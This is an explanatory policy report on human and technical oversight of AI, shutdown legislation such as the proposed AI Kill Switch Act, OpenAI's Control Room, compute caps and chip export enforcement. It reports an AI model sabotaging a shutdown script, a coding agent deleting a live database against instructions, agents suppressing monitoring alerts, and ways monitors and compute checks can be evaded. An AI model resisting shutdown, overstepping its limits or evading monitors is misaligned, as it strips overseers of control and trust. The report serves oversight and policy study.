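Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested automation bias in 2023 by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. The rating scale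 had several categories, so a wrong rating did not always mean a missed cancer.

Teaching people about AI does not solve the problem. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course in AI literacy. The doctors could consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT, but for half of them the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

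Errors were common in both experiments, but a system that is nearly always right may be harder to supervise, because people get worse at finding things they seldom see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with volunteers who searched cluttered images for a particular kind of object. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

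Human oversight has worked better in at least one real workplace. A child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania used software to score how urgently staff should look into each call, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when its score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Besides the score, staff could draw on the call itself and the family's records.

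A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. An overseer is therefore most useful when they have knowledge that the system lacks. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to supervise a model that is better than they are at hacking or research.

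### Time, authority and competence

A legal duty to have a person review each decision can produce almost no review. In 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Formally, doctors had examined the claims, as they were expected to under state rules.

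Hugging Face logged about 17,000 actions during the weekend of the July break-in. A person who spent 30 seconds reviewing each one would need about 142 hours, or three and a half working weeks. Nobody can approve actions one by one as fast as an agent takes them, so a duty to oversee agents has to specify which actions need prior approval, such as using a new credential or connecting to an outside network.

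An overseer also needs the authority to stop the system and no reason to fear using that authority. The on-call staff at OpenAI who advised continuing the evaluation after the June alert may have misjudged the risk or felt pressure to keep a costly test running. A law could require a pause after certain alerts and allow only someone outside the project to lift it.

A regulator could measure an overseer's competence by planting errors, as airports do when they add fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage. If the overseer catches 130 of 200 planted errors, the regulator knows that the overseer misses about a third, and can ask for a lower caseload or a second reviewer. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", which arguably implies a test like this, but it sets no minimum catch rate.

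### Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would issue orders through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would not need their consent or a court's. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives allows an order only after the Secretary determines that one of these has occurred outside testing:

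- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a system behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend and kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

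The order must be proportionate. It could suspend particular accounts, cut off all users, stop the model from producing output or shut it down completely. The company would have to preserve the weights and operating records, warn its users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then have to verify the company's compliance and report to Congress.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no standard of proof for the Secretary's finding and no expiration date for an order.

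The bill grants a narrower power than its supporters describe. In the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation praised the bill for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk" of catastrophe. The bill mentions a credible risk only in a passage about the tools companies might have to maintain. An official with strong evidence of danger would have to wait until an incident had happened before acting.

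The same announcement presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and the Commerce Department's use of export law against Anthropic's models in June. The bill probably would not have authorised an order in either case. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. In June, there was no public evidence that Anthropic's models had resisted control or caused damage on the scale the bill requires.

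But the definition of loss of control is wide and requires no minimum level of harm. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions not to change anything. If a covered model did the same, the Secretary could arguably call it a loss-of-control scenario. The proportionality requirement would then be the main protection against an excessive order.

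The bill remained in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends.

### California's earlier shutdown rule

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to build in a shutdown capability before they began training, but it would not have let any official order a shutdown without going to court.

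| | SB 1047 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million | Computing power worth over $100 million |
| Minimum revenue | None | $500 million from the system in the previous year |
| Start of duty | Before training | After a rule due 90 days from enactment |
| Training and internal use | Covered | Company covered only if it also offers the system to outsiders |
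| Cloud companies | Must be able to cut off customers training or running such models | Covered only if they meet the bill's general tests |
| Who could order a shutdown | A court, if the attorney general sued | Secretary of Homeland Security |

SB 1047 would have suited the July break-in better in one respect, because it had no exception for models that only the developer used. If the prototype was large enough, OpenAI would have needed a working shutdown method in place before training began. The bill would still have let OpenAI decide whether to use that method, unless the attorney general obtained a court order first.

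In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost, regardless of where people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security. California legislators returned to the idea on 7 December 2026, when they introduced a package that would ensure there are emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI, strengthen human oversight and temporarily ban self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

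### What it takes to stop a model

A large model does not run on one machine with one switch. Thousands of chips may be running copies of it for different teams and customers, while agents built on it work inside other companies' systems. To stop it completely, a developer needs control of at least four things:

- **Servers.** The developer must know every place where the model is running, including other companies' data centres, and be able to refuse it computing power.
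- **Credentials.** Passwords and access keys keep working after a model goes silent, so someone has to cancel them. In July, some of the keys belonged to Hugging Face.
- **Copies.** Backups, earlier versions and fine-tuned variants can take over the same work.
- **Running agents.** A script that an agent has already started can carry on without the model. In July, OpenAI had no authority to stop the code that its agents were running on Hugging Face's servers.

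OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company now uses to track every research job in which a model produces output, including training, evaluation and data processing. The system can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model being trained. When they find a problem, they raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk. To stop a job, they send its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the servers temporarily store earlier permissions, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report. If Control Room crashes or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests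 that depend on it. By November, Control Room covered all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, while the company's public services had separate shutdown arrangements.

At the average pace Hugging Face logged in July, the agents would have taken about three more actions there in 35 seconds. A 35-second shutdown would be a large improvement on the weeks that passed between the first warning signs and the end of the break-in. But the 35 seconds start only once someone decides to stop the agents, and OpenAI was slow in July mainly because its staff did not recognise what they were seeing. Control Room also would not have removed the code already running on Hugging Face's servers.

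A model must not be able to tamper with the mechanism that shuts it down. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit group, gave OpenAI's o3 model maths problems and warned it that a script would shut the computer down partway through. The model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in seven of 100. Denying a model computing power does not require its cooperation, unless the model can gain access to the system that grants permission.

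Stopping one model may also have little effect on a company's overall work. On 7 August, OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure environments because of evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the computing power they lost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. By these figures, the total fell by only about 2%. A shutdown order that named one model would leave the developer free to continue the same research with another, unless the order also covered similar models or the research itself.

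The AI Kill Switch Act requires companies to have a shutdown capability but does not require them to test it. Officials would check it only after issuing an order, when a problem such as missing credentials for a server in another country could delay the shutdown. Operators of nuclear power plants regularly test the equipment that shuts down their reactors. An AI statute could require an annual drill in which the company stops a model, revokes its credentials and accounts for every copy.

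### Copies that an order cannot reach

A shutdown order can only make a company use the control it has, and a developer has no control over downloaded copies of an open-weight model. Anyone with a one-gigabit connection can download a two-terabyte model in about four and a half hours. The copy then runs without contacting the developer, and its owner can retrain it to remove the safeguards.

Model weights are hard to recall once they leak. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove links to them, but people kept sharing copies.

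With a suitable law, officials could still order hosting platforms to remove the model's files and cloud companies to stop running it, which would make the model harder to find and more expensive to use on a large scale. They could not stop a company abroad, or someone who ran the model on privately owned chips. People who want the model for a crime are the most likely to ignore such an order.

The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer a model through an interface, a hosted service or something similar. A developer that only published weights would probably fall outside it, while a cloud company that earned enough from hosting the same model could be covered. When updating the definitions each year, the Secretary would have to consider how companies release their weights, and could therefore extend the Act to open-weight developers, who could not carry out its shutdown duty for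 downloaded copies. SB 1047 addressed the same difficulty by limiting its shutdown duty to models that the developer controlled.

Stolen weights raise a similar problem, and so would a model that copied itself to rented servers. The bill counts a model's unauthorised access to its own weights as loss of control. An order would be useful if the company received it before the weights left its systems. Afterwards, investigators would have to find the servers and approach their owners, and the bill's orders are addressed only to the covered company.

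Legal controls on open-weight models are therefore most effective before the weights are published, when the law can require testing, approval or an initial release through a hosted service. But independent researchers and small companies would then have to wait for models they could study and adapt freely.

### AI that develops AI

Leading developers use their models to write code, run experiments and help design the next model. A model could introduce an error or hidden flaw into its successor, and people may not be able to review the work as fast as the models produce it.

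The SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require meaningful human oversight of this kind of development. The phrase needs a definition, because a developer could nominally comply by having an engineer approve a thousand code changes in an afternoon. CAISI could specify which decisions a person must make, such as starting a large training run, changing a model's goals or altering the system that monitors it. It could also require developers to record how long reviewers spent and how often they rejected the work.

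A second bill would only have the government collect information. Reps. George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act the month after the Hugging Face break-in. Whitesides' office says in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI* that CAISI would track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own and test for this ability before deployment. CAISI could also ask developers for estimates of how much work they complete without human review, and how they made those estimates.

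These requests would be part of the testing agreements between developers and the government, so a developer without an agreement apparently would not have to answer them. The announcement also mentions no power to stop anything. The numbers could still be valuable. If a company reported that unreviewed work had risen from 20% to 60% in six months, legislators would know that a duty of human oversight was becoming urgent. They would first need a common definition of review, because two companies could report very different shares for the same practice.

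Much of the supervision will have to come from other AI systems, as it already does in Control Room. People would then mainly check the monitors by planting bad behaviour to see whether they catch it. OpenAI reported in October that agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, which is a reason to keep monitors separate from the systems they watch and to deny those systems the power to change them.

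### Mistaken and abusive shutdowns

Because real emergencies are rare, most alerts from even a very accurate monitor will be false. Suppose that ten of 100,000 jobs are dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise about 1,010 alerts, of which only about ten will be real. That many false alerts would be tolerable if each one paused a single research job for an hour, but not if each one switched off a model that hospitals and banks depended on.

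The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider rules for graduated measures, which would let a company slow a model down, disable one of its abilities or move its users to an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing those rules, but the bill does not repeat this requirement for emergency orders.

Political abuse is harder to prevent, because a minor incident could serve as a pretext for a shutdown order. The company could go to court, but its customers might leave before it won. The report to Congress would make such a pretext riskier to use, although the bill exempts companies' confidential submissions from public records requests.

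Shutdown systems also attract attackers. Control Room blocks all requests when it fails, which is sensible for research because a pause does little harm. If a public service worked the same way, a hostile government could take it offline by attacking its shutdown system. Developers of such services may need several separate controls, or a rule that more than one person must approve a full shutdown.

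Supporters reply that current law is worse. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argues that no law currently guarantees that a company can shut down a model that is out of control. The bill's defined triggers and right of appeal would also give companies more protection than they have under export law.

Congress could reduce the danger further by making emergency orders expire. In federal court, a temporary restraining order issued without hearing the other side lasts at most 14 days, unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side agrees to an extension. A similar limit would let the Secretary stop a model within minutes but require the government to bring its evidence to a judge within two weeks. Letting the Secretary act on strong evidence of imminent danger would also help, because under the present text a system about to cause a disaster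 could keep running until it had caused one or resisted control.

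## Limits on computing power and access to chips

Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running it requires physical chips, and training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them for months. Governments that want to restrict AI development as well as supervise it have therefore looked for ways to limit computing power, or compute.

### Why regulators count compute

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for the interest in controlling compute. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs a building full of machines that use a lot of electricity. Suppliers can refuse to sell or rent the chips. Computing operations can also be counted, so legislators can write a number into law. Algorithms are much harder to control, because a researcher can email a new training method to a colleague.

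Very few companies can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the bottlenecks. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. Governments able to supervise these companies could track nearly every new frontier chip or stop production altogether. Ansari warns that this opportunity is shrinking as more countries learn to make advanced chips.

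### From a model's size to chips and days

In the formula for training compute, 6 × parameters × training tokens, the 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

A model with 10^12 parameters that trains on 2 × 10^13 tokens therefore needs:

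6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

This total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP is 12 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and 20% above the threshold of 10^26 in California's SB 53. But many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the total. If the model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the total would be 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer would still have duties under EU law, but SB 53 would not apply.

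A developer would need about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which went on sale in 2022, to perform 10^26 operations in ninety days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at best, but in training it spends much of its time waiting for data, so 4 × 10^14 is a more realistic average. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, and ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds. Renting the chips at $2 each per hour would cost about $140 million. They would draw about 32 megawatts, roughly as much as 25,000 American homes. A developer using newer, faster chips would need fewer of them.

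### Thresholds and caps

The EU, California, New York and Illinois use compute as a threshold for legal duties. A developer may train as large a model as it likes, provided that it writes the required plans and reports. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, also set a hardware threshold, requiring reports on computing clusters that had fast internal networks and could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would just reach that speed.

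Fixed thresholds go out of date. Ansari notes that the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that once covered two or three companies soon covers many more. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, but the AI Act has no formula for doing so. Some researchers have recommended raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly.

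A cap goes further than a threshold by forbidding training runs above a set size. No enacted law in the EU or the United States contains a cap, but several proposed international agreements do. Most are meant to prevent or delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They are international because a cap in only one country would give developers a reason to train their models elsewhere.

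Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set numerical limits. Ananthi Al Ramiah, Aaron Scher and Andrea Miotti each led one of these four in 2025, and Anthony Aguirre wrote the other. The last column below applies the H100 arithmetic to the caps in these four proposals.

| Proposal | Largest training run allowed (FLOP) | Fastest computing allowed (FLOP per second) | Licensing or monitoring begins at | H100s needed to reach the cap in 90 days |
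|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | – | 3,200 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24; 10^23 for further training of an existing model | – | 10^22 FLOP, or 16 H100s | 320 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^19 | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 per second | 320,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^20 | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 per second | 320,000 |

The proposed caps on training runs differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Scher's cap would forbid runs a tenth of the size that EU law presumes to be risky, while the two highest caps would allow runs ten times SB 53's threshold. Under Miotti's speed limit, a developer would need 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, to reach 10^27 operations, compared with less than four months under Aguirre's.

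In the United States, only the SAFE AI Act would come close to a cap on computing power. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or limit the inputs used to develop them. Computing power is the easiest input to limit. For example, CAISI could forbid a developer from using more than twice the compute it used for its previous model.

A limit on capability growth would address the danger more directly but be harder to apply. Developers cannot predict exactly what a model will be able to do, so they might discover only after training it that it had exceeded the limit. CAISI would have to require tests at intervals during training and a pause if the scores rose too fast, but there is still no agreed test for the most worrying capabilities.

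### Exports and cloud customers

Governments can also control who gets the chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department also used the Act against two Anthropic models in June. Ansari cites an assessment that the chip controls have mostly worked, although smugglers have got chips into China through other countries. The controls give officials no way to check where a chip goes after it is sold.

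A company that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them. Its engineers in Shanghai can train a model on machines in Malaysia without any chip entering China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre now needs a licence for advanced chips if it uses them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, though many American companies' facilities there are exempt.

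The requirement applies to the chips in the data centre, not to the customer's remote use of them. This may help the rule survive a lawsuit, because the Commerce Department concluded in past opinions that using cloud software is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question by giving the department explicit power over remote use. The House passed it in January 2026, but negotiators left it out of this year's defence bill, which includes three other chip measures. Until Congress acts, the administration can narrow or withdraw its rule. The rule also has unusual origins. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

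Such a rule depends on cloud providers knowing who their customers are. Banks already have to identify their customers and, when a customer is a company, the people who ultimately own it. Some researchers want cloud companies to do the same for anyone renting large numbers of chips. Biden's order, since revoked, called for such checks on foreign customers.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that providers also count each customer's chip-hours and raise an alert at set fractions of a legal threshold. They could do this without reading the customer's code or data. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100 chip-hours, so a provider might raise an alert at 35 million. A customer who divided the work equally among eight providers would use fewer than nine million at each, and none would raise an alert. Only an authority that received reports from all eight could add up the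 total. Cloud companies compete with each other and have privacy obligations to their customers, so they are unlikely to pool such records unless a law requires them to.

### Checking what a developer has used

Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and rated how close each was to practical use. The ratings are one engineer's reading of the published literature, though he took the more cautious view when sources disagreed. The table covers the methods most relevant to a compute law.

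| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own figures | In use | The EU, US and UK have no independent technical check on them |
| Cloud billing and usage records | Usable now | Each provider sees only its own customers, and private data centres are missing |
| Software that recognises AI training | Usable now with cooperative customers | Nobody has tested it systematically against disguised work |
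| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough estimates | It cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| On-site inspection | Usable now | It needs many staff and cannot be continuous |
| Chip location checks | Near-term in software; secure hardware needs research | A well-equipped owner might be able to fake a location |
| Metering on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |

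Existing AI laws rely on developers to report their own computing use. A developer that reported 9 × 10^25 operations instead of 1.2 × 10^26 would appear to fall outside SB 53, and California could prove the report false only with internal records or an insider's help. Cloud records are a good second source because a provider has no obvious reason to understate what it billed. Software can also recognise AI training from patterns in power use and network traffic. In one test it was 95% accurate across ten types of model, but none of the cloud customers was trying to evade detection.

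Chip location checks rely on the speed of light, which is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a puzzle that only that chip's secret key can solve, and the answer arrives four milliseconds later. The signal cannot have travelled more than 1,200 kilometres in total, so the chip must be within 600 kilometres. Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 30 milliseconds. A quick answer therefore proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because the network may have been busy.

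Asher Brass and Onni Aarne estimated that this location check would need a few dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The check depends on the chip's key staying secret, and an owner can avoid it by leaving the chip offline, though that would give inspectors a reason to visit. It also cannot reveal who is using the chip.

Metering would count a chip's operations and report the total, or stop the chip at a legal limit. H100s already contain counters that help engineers find faults, but owners can access these counters through ordinary control software, so the counts are not secure enough for a regulator. Chipmakers could instead spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip, or put a separate supervising processor in a tamper-proof case. Ansari cites an estimate that they would need 18 months to four years to develop such a system, and another four years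 to get it into widespread use. If they started in January 2027, metering would be common between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035.

The same hardware could let a government disable chips remotely. In one design, a chip that did not receive a renewed licence would run at 1% of its normal performance. Ansari considers politics the main obstacle, because few countries would buy chips that a foreign government could switch off.

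The methods an international treaty would need most, such as metering and mathematical proof of how a developer trained a model, are the least ready. Ansari argues that they do not have to be impossible to defeat. International nuclear inspectors use seals that show whether anyone has opened a container, and a similar standard for chips would reveal cheating even where it could not prevent it.

### Finding hidden chips

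All of these methods depend on officials knowing where to look. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute cap into three tasks: supervising known facilities, tracking new chips, and finding hidden facilities. They expect the first two to remain feasible even under a low cap. An inspector can cut the power to a known building, and a chip tracked from the factory is hard to lose. But the lower the cap, the smaller the facilities that can break it, and smaller facilities are much harder to find.

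Epoch AI, a research group, traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think owners could be found for most of the rest, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of all the chips to particular buildings, though it was looking only for large ones.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a small building. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container. In one experiment, software analysing satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every one below, although the sample included only four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten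 acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. But even a facility with 10,000 chips or more might escape notice if its owner hid it.

A thousand H100s, probably too few to find by satellite, could break Scher's cap of 10^24 in about a month, but they would take ten months to reach 10^25 and about 79 years to reach 10^27. Enforcing the strictest cap would therefore require by far the most intrusive searches, while enforcement of the highest two could rely mainly on watching very large facilities.

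Hidden data centres are a smaller problem for a domestic law. The companies that train frontier models in the United States are well known, and a regulator could demand their purchase records and electricity bills.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents out computing capacity for training AI models. It was one of Nvidia's largest customers, according to Faisal's *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (2026). US officials suspect it of helping Chinese customers obtain export-controlled chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a census of its chips and says it cooperated with inspectors.

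Before November 2026, the law required a licence to send the most advanced chips to China, whether directly or through another country. It did not generally require one to send them to Singapore or Malaysia, so officials had no routine chance to examine Megaspeed's orders before delivery. The law also did not clearly forbid a data centre in Malaysia from renting its chips to a Chinese company.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a timeline of the Megaspeed case in a joint statement on 16 November. Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The following month, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean police also visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took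 over the criminal side of the case. The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed, but said the government had charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations.

The chips apparently kept coming. In November 2025, five months after Nvidia's ban, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, according to Malaysian trade records. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays this finding from Bloomberg and several others about Nvidia's own checks:

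- Nvidia gave US officials a count of the chips that Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners. It was 50,000 too low.
- Nvidia told officials that it had visited eight data centre operators. Two of them said that they had no Megaspeed hardware.
- In late 2025, Nvidia said it had asked the government whether it had to cut Megaspeed off, and that the answer was no.

An Nvidia spokesman said that the ban remained in force and that the Commerce Department had since allowed Nvidia to send parts and replacement components to Megaspeed.

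The case became a public scandal in November 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair, reportedly with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The government issued its rule on remote access within days. On 23 November it also put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, as Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. American suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything that export law covers, and officials will normally refuse it.

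This failure was partly due to a gap in the law, which the November rule tries to close. But BIS could have listed Megaspeed much earlier, because a listing does not require proof of smuggling. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the official notice cites only a "significant risk" of diversion and does not say that any took place. BIS waited 17 months after its agents' visit, perhaps to avoid disrupting the criminal investigation. During that time, the only barrier was Nvidia's own ban, which Nvidia could have lifted at any time.

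Officials also lacked evidence. They relied on a supplier's count of its own sales and on occasional visits, neither of which could establish where tens of thousands of chips were on a given day. Location checks would have helped detect any shipment of the chips to China, but only customer records could have shown whether Megaspeed was keeping them in Malaysia and renting them to Chinese customers.

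The investigation also depends on other governments, because American agents cannot search a data centre in Singapore without Singapore's help. Singapore is running its own inquiry into whether Megaspeed broke local law, as Wong (2026) reported in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

Even the listing may be easy to avoid. A 2025 rule would have automatically extended such restrictions to companies owned by listed firms, but the government suspended it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps the suspension in place until 10 January 2027. Until then, officials must identify and list each new affiliate by name.

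### The chip bills in Congress

Congress was close to passing three chip measures in early December 2026. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that supporters moved in July to attach them to the annual defence bill, and that Beijing objected that they threatened global supply chains. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed them on 3 December, according to a Politico report cited in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes his endorsement as the last approval the measures needed.

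Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that the negotiated text of the US defence bill, released late on 8 December, contains all three measures on chip exports to China. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the text the next day, before final votes in both chambers. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures are much more likely to pass than any of the bills on frontier models.

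| Measure | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents to China for at least 18 months |
| Chip Security Act | Require exported AI chips to have a means of detecting diversion |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment |

The AI Overwatch Act would bind the administration as well as Nvidia. Officials can currently decide case by case which chips China may buy, and they have allowed some sales of the H200, which is one generation behind Blackwell. Under the Act, they could not approve a Blackwell sale in exchange for a trade concession.

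The Chip Security Act leaves more to officials. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, which could be a location check or a periodic inspection. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment in time. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the objection is a good one, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for the same reason. The requirement would also apply only when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it would miss many chips already abroad.

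The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Rep. Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing. Ansari's rating supports Foster's account for software that measures delays, but not for hardware that could withstand a determined government.

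### How capability escapes compute limits

The most common objection to compute rules is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today could be matched with 10^25 in a little over two years, and a developer that used only that much would have no duties under SB 53. The biggest companies tend to use such gains to build better models instead of cheaper ones, so a threshold would still cover the frontier. But it would miss the growing number of smaller developers whose models had reached a level legislators once considered dangerous. The same trend would weaken a limit on developers' compute, because a developer that could only double its compute each year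 would still see its effective compute grow almost sixfold.

Chip controls cannot easily stop the research behind these gains. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers still need a lot of compute to find out which ones matter.

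Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his earlier proposal has the strictest cap. He concludes that a lasting halt would have to restrict research too. He lists 28 ways to check compliance, including whistleblower rewards, automated review of companies' code and interviews with researchers. Some would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and he acknowledges that some may be undesirable.

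Distillation is another way to avoid the threshold. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model acquires some of the large one's abilities with a fraction of the compute. Someone has to train the large model first, so a cap would still limit the abilities available to copy. But if the threshold applied only to the compute used to train the small model, its developer would be exempt. Legislators could add the large model's compute to the total, but a developer that had collected the answers through an ordinary customer account would not know that figure.

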